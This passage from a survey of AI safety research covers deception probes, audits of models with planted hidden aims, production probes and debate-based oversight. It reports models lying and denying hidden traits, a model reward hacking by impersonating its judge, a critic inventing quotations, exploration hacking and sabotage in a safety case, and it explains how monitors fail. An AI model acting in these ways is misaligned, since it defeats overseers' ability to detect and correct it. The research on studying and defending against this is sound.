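Neither activation separates the labels on its own, but their difference does, so training would find weights such as 1 and −1. With τ = 0, the probe flags every point where x₁ > x₂. A new response at (3, 2.5) scores 0.5, so the probe flags it, but with a higher threshold of 0.8 it would not. Researchers often run the probe on ordinary conversations and set τ so that it flags 1 per cent of them.

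A probe can learn any direction in the model's activations that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. If the deceptive examples share some other feature that the honest ones lack, the probe may detect that feature instead.

### A probe for strategic deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute and describe the method in *Did you lie?*. The training data are simple facts, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each fact stops five words before its end, so the model has not yet said anything true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which uses the same collection of facts, gives an example that stops after "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the activations on the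 last five tokens.

The tests were more realistic. In one, a model playing a trading bot acted on an insider tip and then had to answer its manager's questions about the trade; another used role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe judges a response by its average score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary conversations. Pooling gives long responses more weight. If 98 long responses score near 0 and two very short ones score 5, the short ones contribute so few tokens that the threshold ends up near 0. The probe then flags both short responses, which are 2 per cent of the total. Correcting the threshold reduced detection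 in the role-play test from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

### The labelling problem

Even the corrected figure depends on which responses the researchers labelled deceptive. Three things are easy to confuse here. Suppose someone asks an agent whether last night's backup worked:

| What happened | Said something false | Was instructed to lie | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the log and wrongly reports success | Yes | No | No |
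| The instructions for a game tell the agent to report success after a failure, and it does | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| The agent deleted the backup afterwards and truthfully answers that the backup job ran without errors | No | No | Yes |

Overseers worry most about the last column, strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has the examples needed to test a detector for it. Researchers need responses that they already know to be strategically deceptive, and to know that, they must know what the model believes and wants. When a hungry animal heads for a hiding place, an observer can infer that it expects food there, because its aim is obvious. With a language model, both the beliefs and the aims are in doubt, and many combinations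 of them are consistent with the same text.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways labels go wrong. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, it is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The answer counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

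Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have believed this false claim, in which case it wasn't lying.

A model may even state that its false answer was deliberate. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to thwart the user.

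One response to the problem is to give up on labelling intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. In their training data, the evidence for the belief is mostly in the conversation. For example, a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed. Datasets differ widely in what they label:

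| Data | What makes an example count as deceptive | Closest of the three meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the 2025 probe | The instruction was to be deceptive | Was instructed to lie |
| MASK scenarios with supplied facts | The response contradicts a fact in the instructions | Said something false |
| Test set by Cooney and colleagues | A prompt induced the model to lie about a question it could answer | Was instructed to lie |
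| Training data of Hollinsworth and colleagues | The response contradicts what the model has reason to believe | Said something false, knowingly |

None of these labels means "meant to mislead". *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) comes closer by having a language model look for deceptive plans in the tested model's written reasoning. But its positive label covers both plans the tested model formed unprompted and plans it was instructed to follow, and the method may miss plans the tested model never wrote down.

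The choice of label affects what a probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. The probes did not consistently give lies higher scores than honest answers when applied to a model's own responses in a game. In a control test, the researchers inserted responses that made no true or false claims, and probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A probe can therefore score very well on data labeled by instruction without detecting lies.

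### Detecting knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations, half of which end with the model saying something it knows is false. In many of them, the model answers honestly or dishonestly, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and then replies truthfully or falsely. A probe that detected only the earlier dishonesty would do badly, because a model that admits to a lie is then telling the truth.

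The researchers then tested their probes on agents with an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, filled in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. In one set of tasks, the best probe gave a harmful step a higher score than a harmless one 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold with 1 per cent false alarms, where the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3.

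This is good evidence that probes can be useful monitors of agents and need little compute. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous deception, because the agents had been told to pursue the hidden task. False alarms could also be a problem in long sessions. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would produce at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of harmless 100-step sessions (1 − 0.99^100).

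A method that detects lies won't catch every dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two small models that behave with equal hostility, a liar and a "fanatic". In the layers where a probe for deceptive intent worked best, the fanatic looked much like an honest model. The probe may be working correctly, since a hostile model with nothing to hide has no need to deceive.

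### Auditing models with planted traits

Researchers can also train a model to have a particular trait and to deny it, then test whether auditors who don't know the trait can find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of auditors found the aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the trait in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful added tool used a second model to write varied text for the target to continue, and raised the figure to 58.0 per cent.

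Tools that used the models' internals helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their trait from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. The agent ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools, so these results depend on the agent's skill as well as on the tools.

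When a trait is planted in a model, auditors know how the model was meant to behave but not necessarily what it believes. A model that invents citations and denies it may have learned both habits without believing that it invents citations, in which case its denial isn't a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many of these models, also describes itself unreliably. Before any traits were planted in it, it confessed to four of the *AuditBench* traits in response to 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions.

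Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models and looked for the hidden belief elsewhere. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. Its reasoning also mentioned the belief. The researchers then compared detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. In the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

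| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Method of the 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can verify a lie only if at least one method can detect it. Verified examples therefore exclude the lies that no method can detect, which might be the most worrying ones.

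Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with seven of these hidden traits and one of their own. Their main probe ranked a false denial above an honest one 90.8 per cent of the time for the median model, compared with about 75 per cent for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes. In the best case, it could distinguish identically worded denials that were true for one model and false for another, which no monitor limited to the text could do. But a much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied, did equally well overall, with a median of 91.3 per cent.

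The researchers' own model has a hidden aim of steering people towards a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions describe the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials of this aim to business customers, with 2 per cent false alarms. When the instructions described a user of the free service, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the model's denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the aim in that setting. If so, an auditor who tested only the free version could get an honest denial from a model that deceives its business customers.

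Testing detectors on planted traits is a good way to compare them and expose bad ones. These tests can't yet show how well a detector would work on deception that arises unplanned in ordinary training, because how easily auditors find a planted trait depends heavily on the training method used to plant it.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception by the model. Security experts can label such requests by reading them, so the researchers don't have to establish what Gemini believes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their best probes perform about as well as a language model reading the requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probes add little computation because they use activations that Gemini computes anyway.

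The simplest probe missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden among large amounts of harmless code in very long prompts, because averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score 0, the average is 0.001. The researchers chose a design that averages over short stretches of about ten tokens and uses the highest result, and it missed only 3 per cent. They also combined a probe with a language model that judged only the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of requests, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Determined attackers can still get past all of these detectors.

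### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

Researchers measure a probe's reliability by testing it, even when the probe reads a model's internals. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used knowledge of a model's internals to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They did this for each of 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The robustness proofs for aircraft networks, by contrast, cover only small regions around particular inputs.

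A computer can try all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but requires too much computation for longer lists. The researchers looked for shortcuts by working out how the models find the answer. Each model has a single attention head, which gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates the output.

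This makes most of the trials unnecessary. Take the input 12, 40, 7, 25. The model's output depends on a weighted average, so mixing 12 and 7 can't do more damage than the worse of the two would do alone. If the model is right whenever 40 and 25 appear with only 12s or only 7s, it is also right about the mixture. The proof therefore needs to cover only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other value, which makes fewer than 300,000 cases. Further shortcuts examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst about how they combine:

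| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three values | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also examine parts separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs establish less because, like interval arithmetic, they allow for combinations that can't occur. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 to the correct answer's lead when some input is 1, and 10 and 0 when it is 2. The lead is always 10, but adding each part's minimum gives 0. The correction in the table moves the portion of one part that depends on the shared input into the other part before taking minimums, which gives 10 in this example.

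Small errors also accumulate. Four matrices determine how much attention each number gets, and one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, makes up nearly all of their product. Replacing the product with that pattern loses little accuracy. But when the researchers simplified the matrices before multiplying them, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless. The real errors don't combine that way, but nobody had a short argument to rule it out.

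With this approach, nobody has to trust the explanation of the mechanism, because a wrong explanation leads to a bound that is weak but still valid. At a given proof length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Probes lack this safeguard, because a probe that has learned the wrong feature can still score well on the test data.

Later work has extended these proofs to transformers that do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models, and explores crosscoders, which extract features shared by several layers, as a way around this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches automatically for a small part of a network that provably behaves like the whole throughout a region of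 inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both lines of work are still limited to small models.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying to avoid worst-case assumptions altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), its researchers calculate a network's average output from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. For wide networks, this takes less computation than sampling to similar accuracy. The method gives an estimate, not a guarantee, and so far it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

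Even if such methods worked on a large language model, they would need an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the output is the largest of the four numbers." The statement "the model does not mean to mislead" is not exact enough.

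## Debate as a way to check claims too large to check directly

Most of the checks described so far replace the property that matters with something easier to check. Debate keeps the original question, such as whether a research report is correct, and breaks it into steps small enough for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards only the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

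### Finding a false sum in ten rounds

Suppose Alice claims that the numbers in a list of 1,024 add up to 5,001, when the true sum is 5,000. The judge has no time to add them all. Bob disputes the claim, so Alice has to state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to 5,001. At least one of them must be false, because the true sums of the halves add up to 5,000. Bob picks the half he says is false, and Alice has to split that one in the same way:

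| Round | Numbers still in dispute | Alice's claimed sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 5,001 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 512 | 2,521 | 2,520 |
| 2 | 256 | 1,247 | 1,246 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

After ten rounds, the judge looks up one number, finds a 7 where Alice claimed an 8, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023. A list of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true sums every time, and Bob would have had no false half to pick.

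The judge doesn't have to trust either debater, but the method works only if Bob can tell which half is false. Here he can, by adding up the numbers. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This claim is the linking assumption, and they say only experiments can show where it holds.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved which questions debate could settle in theory. The judge in their theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P, and given a solution to check, it can answer those in NP. With a debate of polynomially many steps, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,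 however long it takes. One example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both played perfectly. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's algorithm always judges the final statement correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since neither AI systems nor people meet these assumptions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks need very little human judgement.

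In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents could not lie about a pixel's colour, but few statements in a debate about research are as easy to verify.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater may use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later, when one meaning has become convenient. To counter this, their rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

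Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody knew. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so it must have factors other than 1 and itself. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factors, and split this into the claims that there are none below some well-chosen number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require progress on factoring the number.

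Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them is false, and Bob has no idea which. He has to guess the half that contains it ten times in a row, so the debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise the judge sees a true statement and Alice wins. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because nearly every step in the dishonest one is also true. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check a large share of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorem from 2018 doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

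Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard. But they could construct less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater makes a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

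*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large program, they would have to explain every piece of the code in advance, which removes much of what made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

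1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the last round, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error was large.

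Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The new rules make honest arguments harder to defend, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part. An honest Alice needs an argument that survives this, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε: when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Some examples show how much ρ can vary:

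| Argument | ρ | Largest chance that the conclusion changes if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that a drug works: 66 of 99 do | about 4 | about 4% |
| Most studies find that a drug works: 50 of 99 do | 50 | 50% |
| A conclusion follows only if all 100 steps are right | 100 | 100% |

With 66 favourable studies, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. With 50, a single bad study is enough.

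The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she has a sufficiently stable argument and can answer the smaller questions it raises. It also shows that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. If only unstable arguments exist for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. However, the bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

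*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. Bob can now win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of its parts at random, with suitable probabilities. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, but no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or unsupportive, so a random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her.

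If the debate continues through five such levels, the probability falls to 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, so it takes on the order of 1,000 repetitions to catch her. With 99 papers at each level, checking every branch would mean checking 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. When every part of an argument has to be right, ρ equals the number of parts and the method doesn't reduce the amount of checking.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only to answer individual questions. Unstable arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers can make a further assumption about how people judge.

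### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments mostly used questions about short stories. Debate helped when the debaters could read the whole story and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used this set-up. But the judge may benefit simply from seeing the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks with no hidden text, using weaker models as judges. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

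In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

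Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model instead argued for an assigned side and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Groups whose members voted with different weights did best, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a debate even when they start out wrong. But 57.6 per cent is still poor for checking an important claim, since tossing a coin would give 50. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

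### Experiments with weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help model judges. Without added instructions about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be chance. When several copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

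Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge, a weaker model, can see the problem and the solution. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, measured by a score that counts right and wrong solutions equally:

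| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three critic-judge pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. These differences plausibly explain when debate helps, but five pairs are too few to establish that. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

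Those judges faced debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's verdict was the reward, and they used the true answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

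When the model was trained alongside a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent. The two-point gain from adding the critic is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic didn't become an honest adviser. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the judge rejected them, and by the end it rarely conceded. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. Letting the solver reply improved that judge's verdicts, though it didn't in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they may be too short to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues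 think debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules prevent it. Nobody knows whether the benefit extends to questions without a verifiable answer, for which overseers need debate most.

### A safety case based on debate

Even a reliable debate method would be only part of the evidence that an AI system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

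Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument rests on four claims.

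**Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** Developers can confirm that further training no longer raises the reward, and a mathematical proof could show that good strategies exist within realistic computing limits. Developers must still judge whether training has found one. The agent might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them (exploration hacking), and its reward would then level off too early. Buhl and colleagues list possible tests for this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

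**An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.** A proof could establish that a short debate gives nearly the same result as examining every possible argument and counterargument, but someone must still judge whether that exhaustive process would find the truth. Some true claims may rest on experience that nobody can spell out in steps. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part passes when the judge checks it alone.

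This claim also requires human judgements to be free of large systematic errors. Researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers. Participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong about four times in ten after a debate, but they judged whole debates rather than the small final claims that this method would give them.

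**The agent stays about as accurate in use.** The company would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it on the results. Procedures can be used to confirm that this happens as often as planned. The retraining preserves accuracy only if the first two claims are true. Otherwise, it reinforces the wrong behaviour.

**A few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.** Part of this claim rests on a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1 per cent of its actions are harmful, and sabotage takes five harmful actions. If errors are independent, about 0.4 per cent of runs contain five or more. But an agent that concentrated its errors could commit five in every fifth run with the same average error rate, so the chance of sabotage could be as high as 20 per cent. Experts also have to estimate how many harmful actions sabotage requires, and an agent might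 achieve it by writing subtly misleading papers over many runs, without taking any action that a debate would flag.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so they don't have to determine whether the agent means to deceive. They acknowledge that more research is needed on how far honest answers lead to acceptable actions. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

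### Weak premises in a tidy structure

Safety engineers have long warned of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A diagram can present a guess in the same way as a proof. If the four claims were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66 per cent. If one of them had a 50 per cent chance instead, the figure would be 36 per cent. Buhl and colleagues state their claims as true or false for simplicity, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities.

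Feakins and colleagues discuss two criticisms of safety cases for AI. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that safety cases let a developer stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case avoids both problems, because engineers collect evidence and revise the argument from the start of design until they retire the system. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not just because test flights don't end in crashes.

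But they accept much of the criticism as it applies to AI. Most proposed AI safety cases focus on the moment of release, and often their only argument is that the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards early, record what they did about each one and have someone take responsibility for the remaining risk. This would make omissions easier to notice, but wouldn't supply the missing evidence about exploration hacking or human error.

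Buhl and colleagues' format is another partial answer. It requires the writer to list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank where they had none, including for the claim that the exhaustive process is stable. As with proofs about a world model, stating a premise doesn't make it true. Buhl and colleagues could leave blanks because they were planning research, but a company that wants to release a product has a reason to fill them in regardless. The format therefore protects the public only if the reviewers are independent and can reject the case.
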